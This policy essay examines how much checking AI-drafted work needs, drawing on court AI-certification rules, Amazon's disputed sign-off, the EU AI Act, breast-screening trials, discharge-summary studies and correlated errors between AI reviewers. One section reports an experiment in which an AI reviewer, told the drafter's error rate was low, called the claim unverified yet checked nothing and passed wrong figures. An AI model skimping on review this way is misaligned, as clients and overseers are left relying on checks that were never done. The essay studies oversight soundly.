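Whether this rule supports extra checks for AI depends on which filings need the certificate, and published accounts conflict. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, describes mandatory human review of filings that use AI. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) described the September proposal the same way. РАПСИ also begins by mentioning AI-prepared documents, but its detailed summary describes a human review requirement that isn't limited to them, and says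 the court does not prohibit AI. It also lists duties that make sense for any filing, such as having support in the record for factual claims.

Those details fit a certificate required for all filings better than one required only for AI drafts. If the certificate is general, the court responded to AI errors by tightening the procedure for everyone, which supports the case for one standard. If it applies only to AI-assisted filings, the Tenth Circuit has adopted extra checks for AI drafts.

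Other courts' rules are easier to classify:

- **Checks on AI content only.** The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* applies only when someone has used generative AI in drafting. A person responsible for the document must then verify whatever the AI produced or modified. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports a similar duty in Connecticut, which covers AI-produced evidence as well as citations and carries the threat of sanctions that end the case.
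- **A declaration for every filing, with checks on AI content only.** A federal judge's order in Colorado, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, makes everyone who contributed to a filing state whether they used generative AI. If they did, they must also certify that a human reviewed the AI's language, even if someone edited it later.
- **The same check on all citations.** A California bill described by ComplexDiscovery prohibits court papers with any citation that a responsible attorney "has not personally verified". This covers citations from AI and from anywhere else.

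They also disagree about who must check. The Colorado order accepts review by "the filer or another human", so Floyd's plan to leave the checking to his paralegal might have satisfied it if she had done it. The California bill requires an attorney to check. Who checks probably affects the quality of the check more than whether the certificate mentions AI, because the checker must be able to tell whether a case supports the argument.

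### Errors since 2023

Most of these rules respond to the kind of error made in *Mata*, citing a case that does not exist. That error may be getting rarer. Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant, keeps a worldwide database of court cases involving citations fabricated by AI. Henderson reports that Charlotin found fewer such cases in 2026, which he attributes to greater awareness of the problem and better language models.

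His two explanations support different policies. If lawyers have become more careful, verification rules and well-publicised sanctions may be part of the reason, and dropping them could undo the progress. If the models have improved, a special check for nonexistent cases takes as long as before but finds fewer of them. A count of cases can't show how much each explanation contributed. It also includes only fabrications that somebody noticed and a court dealt with, so the count could fall partly because judges no longer bother to write about them.

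Checking only for invented cases would miss some recent errors. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reports that in September 2026 New Mexico's highest court found invented witnesses and police testimony in a defence lawyer's brief in a murder appeal. The court fined him $5,000, according to Law360's *New Mexico Atty Hit With $5K Fine For Bot-Tainted Brief*. Exposing the invented witnesses required comparing the brief with the trial record, not just looking up the cited cases. *Justices ask lawyer about 'significant errors' in AI filing* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that West Virginia's justices questioned a lawyer about misquotes and inaccuracies as well as fabricated syllabus points, which are the court's own summaries of the law it has decided.

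A few rules are dated. Shawnee County District Court's *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a Kansas rule, still names Google Bard, a chatbot that Google renamed in 2024. It requires filers to check AI content against printed law reports, legal databases or "other reliable means". Reports and databases are good for checking a doubtful case, but not doubtful testimony.

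The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Standing Order 26-01 Use of AI* is broader, and covers paraphrases, legal analysis and factual background as well as citations. The Tenth Circuit requires that the decisions cited support the arguments and that the record support the facts, which is also broad enough to cover the newer errors. These rules can still apply if models stop inventing cases, since a real case can fail to support the argument.

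As a rule gets broader, however, it has less to do with AI, because human lawyers also misquote decisions and overstate what courts held. Treating AI drafts differently then requires evidence, from comparisons with human drafts, that AI drafts contain more of these errors or make them harder to spot.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off

Software companies face the same choice, but no court makes it for them. In March 2026 Amazon's retail business held a meeting about a series of outages. *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a *Financial Times* report republished by Ars Technica, draws on an internal briefing note. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected a large part of the system, and mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also listed new uses of generative AI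 that did not yet have fully developed good practices and safeguards.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, reportedly wrote that the company would introduce more safeguards, including requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

Amazon disputed this account. It told Rogelberg that the meeting was a regular weekly review, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* adds that, according to CNBC, someone removed the point about generative AI from the memo before the meeting. The removal fits both accounts, since a company might delete a statement because it was true but embarrassing or because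 it was wrong.

The dispute makes the episode poor evidence that AI-written code caused outages, and the episode provides no evidence that senior sign-off would have prevented them. But the reported policy reasonably illustrates the argument for extra checks. It would have required a more experienced reviewer when an engineer with a short record used a tool with incomplete safeguards, but no second signature when a senior engineer used the same tool. This resembles the reasoning in *Del Biaggio*, where the judges cared whether the person checking was qualified to find the errors.

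Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Tech Brew that "the bar for AI code is the human error rate". He also worried that errors could become more widespread if all the large cloud companies used the same AI coding platform. A careless engineer usually damages one company's systems, but a flaw in a widely used model could appear in many companies at once. This is some reason to check AI code more than human code even when the two are equally accurate on average, although a company cannot find out what has gone wrong elsewhere by checking its own code.

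### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

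The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and tools that help judges research facts and law, but not a lawyer's use of a chatbot to write a brief. Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 therefore requires extra checks specifically for AI, but their extent depends partly on the stakes.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in the listed areas and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. So there is no record yet of how well Article 14 works. Its reference to automation bias is sensible, but making overseers aware of the bias is unlikely to be enough, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent it.

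### Whether another check helps

Critics can accept the points above about licences and track records and still object that extra checks will fail in practice. They expect tired reviewers to skim the drafts and sign them, delaying the work without making it more accurate. Research on inattentive reviewers gives this objection some support, and simple arithmetic shows how checks could fail this way.

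Suppose a draft has 40 errors and one reviewer finds half of them, leaving 20. A second reviewer who finds half of the remainder leaves 10. Now suppose that each reviewer relaxes because the other is also checking, and finds only 30% of the errors in front of them. The first leaves 28 and the second leaves about 20, so the two reviews together catch about as many errors as one careful review. In practice the second reviewer may do even worse, since the remaining errors are likely to be harder to find. Floyd and his paralegal are an extreme case of two people each relying on the other.

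Certificates are also weak because they add only a promise to check. The Oklahoma judge in *Mattox* already had guidelines on disclosing and certifying AI use, but the lawyers broke them, along with Rule 11, the general federal rule on what lawyers certify when they sign. A lawyer who would file a brief without reading it may also sign a certificate without reading it. Certificates probably help most with lawyers who don't know that AI invents things, and there should be fewer such lawyers each year.

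The complaint about delay is less convincing for court filings. A lawyer who read the cases while writing the brief needs only a minute to certify that she did. One who relied on AI will need hours to read them, but the older duty already required that reading. The rule takes away only the time saved by not reading, so most of the delay falls on the lawyers whose work most needs checking.

Some judges go further and require work written without AI, which eliminates the saving from using it. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes an order requiring lawyers who had filed AI fabrications to submit new pleadings written entirely by humans. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has also banned position papers written by AI. A general ban on AI drafts would be hard to defend on grounds of accuracy, because it would also exclude drafts that someone had checked thoroughly.

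The objection is stronger in software. A senior engineer who has to approve a junior's AI-assisted change has done none of the work beforehand, so the whole review is extra time. Tech Brew notes that companies can already generate far more software than they can easily review. If senior engineers cope by skimming, their sign-off adds a delay and another name but little scrutiny. Their time would be better spent on a task they can't complete just by reading the draft, such as running the changed code on the inputs most likely to break it. A lawyer could similarly open each cited case and mark the passage that supports the argument.

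## The case for setting checks by measured error and stakes

Human experts don't all get the same review. A hospital has someone watch a new surgeon's first operations and later lets the same surgeon work unobserved. Supporters of the third position want to treat AI similarly, setting the amount of checking for each source by its measured error rate and how serious an error would be.

### How auditors decide what to check

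Auditors have put this approach into written rules. The PCAOB's standard on supervising an audit team, AS 1201, bases the amount of supervision on the client's size and complexity, the work assigned, the risk of material misstatement, and each team member's knowledge, skill and ability. The team's work all supports a single opinion on the accounts, and that opinion must meet the same bar no matter who did the work.

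Auditors also rely on outside experts, such as an actuary who estimates what a company owes its pensioners. The international standard ISA 620 requires the auditor to evaluate whether the expert has the necessary competence, capabilities and objectivity, and then whether the expert's findings, assumptions and methods are reasonable. How much the auditor checks depends on the risk of misstatement, the importance of the expert's work to the audit, and the auditor's experience with the expert's earlier work. The PCAOB has similar requirements.

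ISA 620 defines an expert as a person or an organisation, so it doesn't cover a language model, but its criteria of competence and objectivity carry over fairly well. For a model, competence means how often it gets this kind of task wrong. How to apply objectivity is less obvious, because a model owns no shares in the client but may produce the answer that the user seems to want.

Auditors mostly judge an expert such as an actuary by qualifications and reputation, not by a measured error rate. They could measure an AI model's error rate, because a firm can run the model on 500 old cases with known answers in an afternoon. No actuary would agree to such a test. The largest firms don't seem to have taken this opportunity. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, published its first guidance on AI in audits and a review of how the six largest firms approve automated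 tools. The review found that the firms were generally not measuring how the tools affected audit quality.

### How much checking is enough

Suppose that a draft contains a serious error with probability q, that an escaped error costs L, and that a reviewer's time costs c per minute. If there is an error, Lijo's search curve puts the chance of having found it after e minutes at 1 − exp(−ke). Here k is one divided by the average search time, so a larger k means that errors are easier to see. The expected cost of handling the draft is

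total cost = c × e + q × L × exp(−ke).

The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the expected loss from errors that escape. Each extra minute of checking costs the same but removes less of the expected loss than the minute before it. The cheapest place to stop is where another minute would cost as much as it saves, which is where c = kqL × exp(−ke). Solving for e gives the cheapest effort:

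e* = (1/k) × ln(kqL/c).

Putting e* back into the expression for escaped errors shows what share of drafts still go out with an error:

q × exp(−ke*) = c/(kL).

The error rate q no longer appears in the result. A source that errs more often gets a longer check, and its finished work is then as good as anyone else's. This is the best argument for the third position, because holding drafts with different error rates to the same standard requires different amounts of checking. If q is already below c/(kL), the formula for checking time gives a negative number of minutes, which means checking costs more than it saves.

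As an example, let an escaped error cost $1,000 and a reviewer's time cost $2 a minute.

| Error rate (q) | Visibility (k) | Cheapest check | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.5 | 4.6 minutes | 0.4% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 3.2 minutes | 0.4% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 3.7 minutes | 0.8% |
| 0.4% | 0.5 | none | 0.4% |

If the first row is a human draft and the second an AI draft, the AI draft needs about a third less checking to reach the same quality. In the third row, the AI draft is as accurate as in the second, but its errors are half as visible. It needs a longer check, and twice as many errors still go undetected.

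The third row is a problem for supporters, because with the cheapest checks the two drafts no longer meet the same standard. An institution that insists on 0.4% would have to spend 6.4 minutes on the AI draft, which raises the total expected cost from $15.33 to $16.88. Most people who depend on the document would probably think the extra $1.55 worth paying. Making the errors easier to see, for instance by requiring a source link beside each claim, may be better still. If that raised k from 0.25 to 0.5, it would shorten the cheapest check and halve the escaped errors. Finding out whether AI errors are harder to see than human ones requires comparing actual drafts.

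The example also shows that tailored checks are worthwhile only when error rates differ widely between sources. Giving the 2% draft the full 4.6-minute check wastes only 77 cents, so a firm whose sources' error rates differ by a factor of two could reasonably use one procedure for all of them. Giving the same check to a source that errs in 0.4% of drafts wastes $5.61 per draft, more than the $4 its errors would cost if nobody checked.

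The amount of checking also depends on who chooses it. The reviewer spends the time, but someone else often suffers the loss from a missed error. A lawyer whose main worry is a $1,500 fine will check as though the loss, L, were $1,500, even if the client could lose a house. Courts and employers therefore can't rely on reviewers' judgement alone. They have to set L themselves, or set the required standard directly and work out how much checking it takes to meet it.

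### What happens when the error rate is wrong

Lijo derives the same rule using minutes as the unit, and adds the time needed to repair an error the reviewer finds. In one of Lijo's examples, it takes five minutes on average to find a defect, ten minutes to repair it, and ten hours to deal with one that escapes. Checking then saves time if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. The mathematics comes from Bernard Koopman's work on search for the US Navy in the 1940s, but Lijo draws a new conclusion about AI. Until a model's defect rate falls below the threshold, improving the model speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the errors left in it, because a reviewer who knows about the improvement will check less.

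That result depends on the assumed search curve. In Lijo's simulations with other curves, the share of escaped errors changes with the model's error rate. A more robust finding is that reviewers who trust a model too much save time but let through at least as many errors. Overestimating and underestimating the error rate also have unequal effects. In the example above, with a model well over the threshold, believing that it is ten times more reliable than it is wastes 33.5 minutes per task, including the time spent dealing with the extra errors, compared with about seven minutes for believing that it is ten times less reliable.

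Lijo tested these ideas on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked one-page briefs drafted by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Each brief gave three financial figures for each of three companies, and some briefs contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up any of the nine figures in the companies' official filings. It was instructed to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

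When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. The formula predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer checked either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5% it checked every figure in just over half of them, and at 10% and above it checked every figure in all of them. Partial checks would have been useful, since in another part of the experiment a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

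Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of the drafts were wrong, when the true rate was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews the model looked up nothing, and nine of the 40 briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. None did when the reviewer was given the true rate. Based on the minutes the instructions assigned to checks and errors, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes per brief in escaped errors. In another version, Lijo also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews the model labeled the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

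The reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so its failure was complacency, not automation bias. In a separate comparison, Lijo gave the same model no information about the drafter, and it checked every figure in all 20 briefs. Giving a reviewer a flattering error rate can therefore be worse than giving it none, which should worry anyone planning to set checks from error rates that suppliers publish.

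One independent researcher ran this small experiment on a single reviewer model that was following arithmetic in its instructions. It provides no direct evidence about how people review. A human reviewer might distrust a 3% figure, or ignore an accurate 30% figure because the deadline is in an hour.

### When one reader is enough

Lijo's experiment also gives a small example of review that improved nothing. Apart from the planted errors, Haiku made no mistakes in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. If we count the 140 clean briefs as independent audits, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2.1%. That is well under the 4.5% at which a full check starts to pay for itself, so a client with those costs could have skipped the review.

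Breast screening provides much better evidence that some AI work needs less human review. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, which finds more cancers than a single reading but roughly doubles the work. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could do part of this work. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a procedure in which AI gave each examination a risk score. According to Lund University, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. About 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single radiologist, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

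The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, comes close to a count of escaped errors. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some of the tumours grow after the screening, but readers missed others that were visible. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The rate was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm with AI.

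ecancer, a cancer news site, reported that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%. That goes too far. The ratio between the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a substantial improvement or a modest deterioration. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out a rate more than 20% worse, and they could. The trial therefore set one bar and showed that a procedure with far fewer human readings met it.

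In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, one radiologist working with an AI system also did no worse than two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) includes the trial in its review of 26 studies.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial that went further and let AI clear some women without any human reading. The trial compared standard double reading with an AI procedure on the examinations of the same 31,301 women. In the AI procedure, the AI declared low-risk examinations normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard reading. But it also called back 14.8% more women for further tests and failed the trial's test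 for recalls. Most women who are called back turn out not to have cancer, so a complete version of L has to include the harm from false alarms as well as from missed cancers.

These results don't justify buying a system and halving the number of radiologists at a hospital, because the system may be less accurate there. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies of AI reading mammograms alone. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.89, but they would expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. They concluded that each programme must first test a system on its own patients rather than assume the average applies. They support AI as a second reader and for sorting examinations, but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

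England is now testing AI-aided breast cancer screening in the EDITH trial, which began in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years at a cost of £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every image. Xinhua reporter 张 (2026) writes in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that the health service will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as current practice.

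### Radiologists who see the AI's answer

The effort formula assumes that a reviewer only removes errors. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found a case where that assumption fails. They asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from past patients with an AI system's estimate of how likely each condition was, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. They scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since many of the conditions have no definitive test.

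The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists towards its answers but did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when it was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI had not seen, did make them more accurate. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's estimates.

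Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave too little weight to the AI. In the model that best fits their answers, the AI's evidence has a weight of 0.26 and their own has a weight of 0.88, whereas combining the evidence correctly would give both a weight of 1. Second, they treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. For example, if a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspect pneumonia, and the AI gives pneumonia a 40% chance because of the same shadow, the radiologist may count the shadow twice and become more confident than the image justifies.

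Underweighting the AI is the opposite of automation bias. This doesn't refute the research on pilots, but it means that reviewers can err in either direction, so the direction has to be measured.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case if the hospital knows only the AI's estimate. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's reading costs about $10. When a missed diagnosis is very expensive, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly those where the AI is unsure, and in most of these they should not see the AI's answer. Only a few cases should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer, though many more would if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

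This conflicts to some extent with MASAI, where nearly every examination in the AI group went to a radiologist who could see the AI's marks, and the results were good. But the other study used an academic chest X-ray system on old cases and showed radiologists a list of probabilities, while MASAI used a breast screening system on current patients and marked places in the image. MASAI also tested the whole procedure at once, so we can't tell whether the marks helped or the benefit came from sending the riskiest examinations to two readers. Both studies still support using the AI's own assessment of a case to decide how much human attention it gets.

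That idea is harder to apply to written drafts. An X-ray system gives a probability for each condition, and researchers can check whether cases rated at 10% turn out positive 10% of the time. A language model that drafts a 30-page brief makes hundreds of claims, usually without a tested probability for any of them, so the reviewer can't easily tell which few need a lawyer. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues cautioned that their advice to separate human and AI work may not hold for generative AI.

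### The price of knowing the error rate

Setting checks this way requires knowing the error rate, which can change with each new release of a model. A firm that has spent months testing a model may find that the supplier has replaced it. MASAI began recruiting in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026, so a hospital that acts on them may well be buying a later version of the software than the trial tested.

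Starting again is expensive. To say with 95% confidence that a source's error rate is below some threshold, a firm must audit about three divided by the threshold drafts and find no errors. In the example with a 0.4% threshold, that means about 750 drafts. If each audit takes 20 minutes at $2 a minute, the audits cost $30,000. If the model's true error rate is only 0.1%, dropping the 4.6-minute check would save about $8 per draft, so the audits would pay for themselves after some 3,600 drafts, provided that the supplier doesn't change the model first. But a model with that error rate has less than a 50% chance of getting through 750 audits without an error.

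A firm has cheaper ways to keep up with new versions. It can keep a private set of old cases with known answers and test each new version on them before using it. It can also ask the supplier to keep the old version available, and continue auditing a random sample of finished work. These methods should quickly catch a large rise in the error rate, but they are much worse at detecting a rise from 0.3% to 0.6%. A change that small matters less unless the errors are very serious.

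Rare, grave errors are a bigger problem. Suppose a model makes an ordinary $1,000 error in 4% of drafts and a $1 million error in one draft out of 10,000. The ordinary errors cost an average of $40 per draft and the grave ones $100, but a test on 750 drafts would most likely contain no grave errors. To show that grave errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 drafts, reviewers would have to audit about 30,000 drafts and find none. Even the MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women, could not show whether AI had raised or lowered the rate of interval cancers, which affect fewer than two women in 1,000.

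Measured error rates are therefore a poor guide to the worst errors, and fixed rules work better. A hospital can require a pharmacist to check every dose above a set maximum, regardless of who wrote the prescription or how good their record is. Supporters of the third position can consistently accept such rules, since they already base checks partly on stakes. But for the gravest errors, their position then looks much like using the same procedure for everyone.

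Someone also has to pay for the measuring. EDITH will cost about £14 per woman in public money, and charities and the Swedish government funded MASAI. Health systems can justify this because they screen millions of people in nearly the same way. A small law firm that files 40 briefs a year would need almost 19 years to accumulate 750 to audit. Suppliers have the money and the data, but they also have a reason to report low error rates, and Lijo's reviewer shows the harm an understated rate can do. Malpractice insurers may be better placed to do the measuring, since they cover many firms and lose money if they underestimate the risk.

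Until someone pays to measure an AI tool's error rate, a firm has to guess it. The firm should guess high, because trusting a tool too much usually does more harm than trusting it too little, so it should check the AI's drafts more closely than its own experience with them seems to require. For a firm without data, the third position therefore leads to much the same practice as the second, at least for work where a missed error is expensive.

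## Do AI drafts fail differently from human drafts?

A firm that can't measure an AI tool's error rate can still learn something from studies that give people and AI the same task and have experts judge the results without knowing who wrote them. Hospitals suit such studies because they produce many similar documents. Two of the larger studies compared discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital.

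### Discharge summaries

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarise 100 hospital stays from the clinical notes. For *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians compared these summaries with the ones the patients' own doctors had written. Two hospital physicians checked each summary against the full notes and counted its errors.

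| Average errors per summary | AI | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Invented facts | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The AI summaries had 60% more errors than the doctors' summaries, and omissions account for about four-fifths of the difference. The AI did not invent facts more often than the doctors did. Some of the doctors' apparent inventions may have been true, since a doctor can know things about a patient that aren't in the notes.

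The average AI error was about as serious as the average human error, scoring 1.35 against 1.34 on the physicians' 0-to-7 scale of potential harm. Six errors by the AI and five by doctors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm, and ten of these eleven were omissions. As whole documents, the AI summaries scored higher for harm than the doctors' summaries (0.84 against 0.36), probably because they contained more errors.

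A review that caught 37% of the AI's errors would have brought its summaries down to the doctors' 1.82 errors per summary. But a reviewer usually can't spot an omission from the summary alone and has to check the notes. Little in the AI summaries would have prompted that check, since the physicians rated their overall quality about the same as the doctors' (3.67 and 3.77 out of 5) and found them more coherent. The comparison was slightly unfair to the AI, because nobody had edited its summaries, while the doctors' were the versions in the hospital's records.

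In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison at a Dutch university hospital, with 292 pairs of summaries and the newer GPT-4o. Two clinicians scored each pair without knowing which summary was AI-generated. The AI summaries were again less complete and more concise, averaging 124 words against the doctors' 204, but this time they scored about as well as the doctors' for correctness.

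The better model may explain part of that, and the study's design may explain some too, because the Dutch reviewers did not have the patients' full records. They could notice a statement that made no medical sense, but not a plausible false one. Their scores therefore measure how correct the summaries looked. Mehri and colleagues reply that family doctors often read discharge summaries without the full records too. That is a reasonable defence of the design, but it is also a good reason for someone with the record to check the summary before it leaves the hospital.

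The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both kinds of summary, so a hospital that looked only at the median would miss some bad failures. Both reviewers said they would not trust nine of the AI summaries, while no doctor's summary was rejected by both. Twenty AI summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and half of these left out the course of the patient's illness.

AI does not always leave out more than people do. Ambient scribes are programs that listen to a medical appointment and draft the note. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes. The AI notes scored higher than the clinicians' for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). Eighteen pairs are too few to conclude much from the gap in accuracy, but the result for thoroughness is plausible because a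 clinician who types up an appointment from memory forgets things that a recording preserves. A model that summarises a week of notes, by contrast, has to leave some material out.

The type of patient matters too. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a research review, describes a comparison of AI and human scribes over 710 emergency visits. Their notes were of similar quality for adults, but the AI's were worse for children. In an older study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, AI notes scored lower than physicians' for correctness (4.52 against 4.90) and patient safety (4.06 against 4.50).

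Some AI errors are unlike anything a person would write. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and the blood-pressure drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. These mistakes are alarming, but hardly anyone would miss them when signing a note. The same clinic also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology draft, after a patient had mentioned a past cancer. A busy cardiologist could easily miss that error because it reads like something a doctor would write.

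A discharge summary condenses facts already in a file, while a legal memo or a company valuation also takes research and judgement, so the error counts may not carry over to other professions. But lawyers and analysts also face errors that show up only when someone compares the draft with its source. Citation errors are the most familiar example.

### Wrong citations

Human authors often misreport what they cite. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations in the medical literature. By "quotation" they mean any claim attributed to a source. They found that 16.9% of the quotations were wrong and 8.0% were seriously wrong, which usually means the source did not support the claim at all.

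In one minor error, an author wrote "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a serious one, authors made a confident claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. At the average error rate, an article with 40 references contains about ten wrong quotations, five of them serious. The studies varied so much that a new one could find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%, but the average has not improved since the 1980s. Most of the quotations came from peer-reviewed articles, so these errors got past review, and their number suggests that reviewers seldom open the sources.

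Baethge and Jergas distinguish misquotations from technical errors in the reference itself. Language models have made a third kind of error common, the fabricated citation.

| Error | What is wrong | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reference | The source is real, but the author's name or the page number is wrong | Look up the details |
| Misquotation | The source is real but does not support the claim | Read the source |
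| Fabricated citation | The source does not exist | Search for it |

The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* describes fabricated citations analyzed by GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker. A few were obvious, such as a paper by "John Doe and Jane Smith". Others combined the titles and authors of real papers, changed a real title slightly, or expanded an author's initials into a guessed first name.

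Made-up references in AI drafts look right because a language model writes a reference by producing words that are likely to come next. A likely reference on kidney disease has authors who study kidneys, a journal that publishes such work and a recent year, all in the proper format. An expert who recognises the names may be reassured. But in human drafts, reviewers can often use untidiness as a clue, because an author who misspells a name may also have been careless about the content.

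An example with invented numbers shows how much untidiness can help a reviewer find errors. Suppose people write 1,000 references and get 100 wrong. Half of the wrong references are visibly untidy, compared with 5% of the correct ones. A reviewer who checks only the 95 untidy references will find 50 of the 100 errors. Now suppose an AI also writes 1,000 references and gets 100 wrong, but all 1,000 are tidy. A reviewer who checks 95 of these at random will find only nine or ten of the 100 errors on average.

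Fabricated citations are nevertheless among the easiest errors to find. Searching for a title takes a minute, and software can do it for a whole reference list. Misquotations take much longer to find because someone has to read the source and understand the claim. Fabricated citations make it necessary to check that sources exist, but that check is quick enough to run on every draft, whoever wrote it. Human drafts have needed the slower check for misquotations since at least the 1980s. The evidence on citations therefore supports better checks for all drafts more than it supports special rules for AI.

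### When two models make the same mistake

Organisations that are short of reviewers often ask a second AI model to check the first one's work. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often both accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

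Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. In an example with 1,000 false claims, the drafting model accepts 10% of them and the checking model would accept 5% of them.

| Overlap between the errors | False claims both accept | Share of the drafter's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance (ρ = 0) | 5 | 95% |
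| Correlation of 0.25 | 21 | 79% |
| As much as possible | 50 | 50% |

The checker is equally accurate in all three rows. A correlation of 0.25 is about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between the text answers of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. At that correlation, a firm that multiplied the two error rates would expect five false claims to get through, but about 20 would.

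Different companies' models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but other models become less likely to catch the ones that remain.

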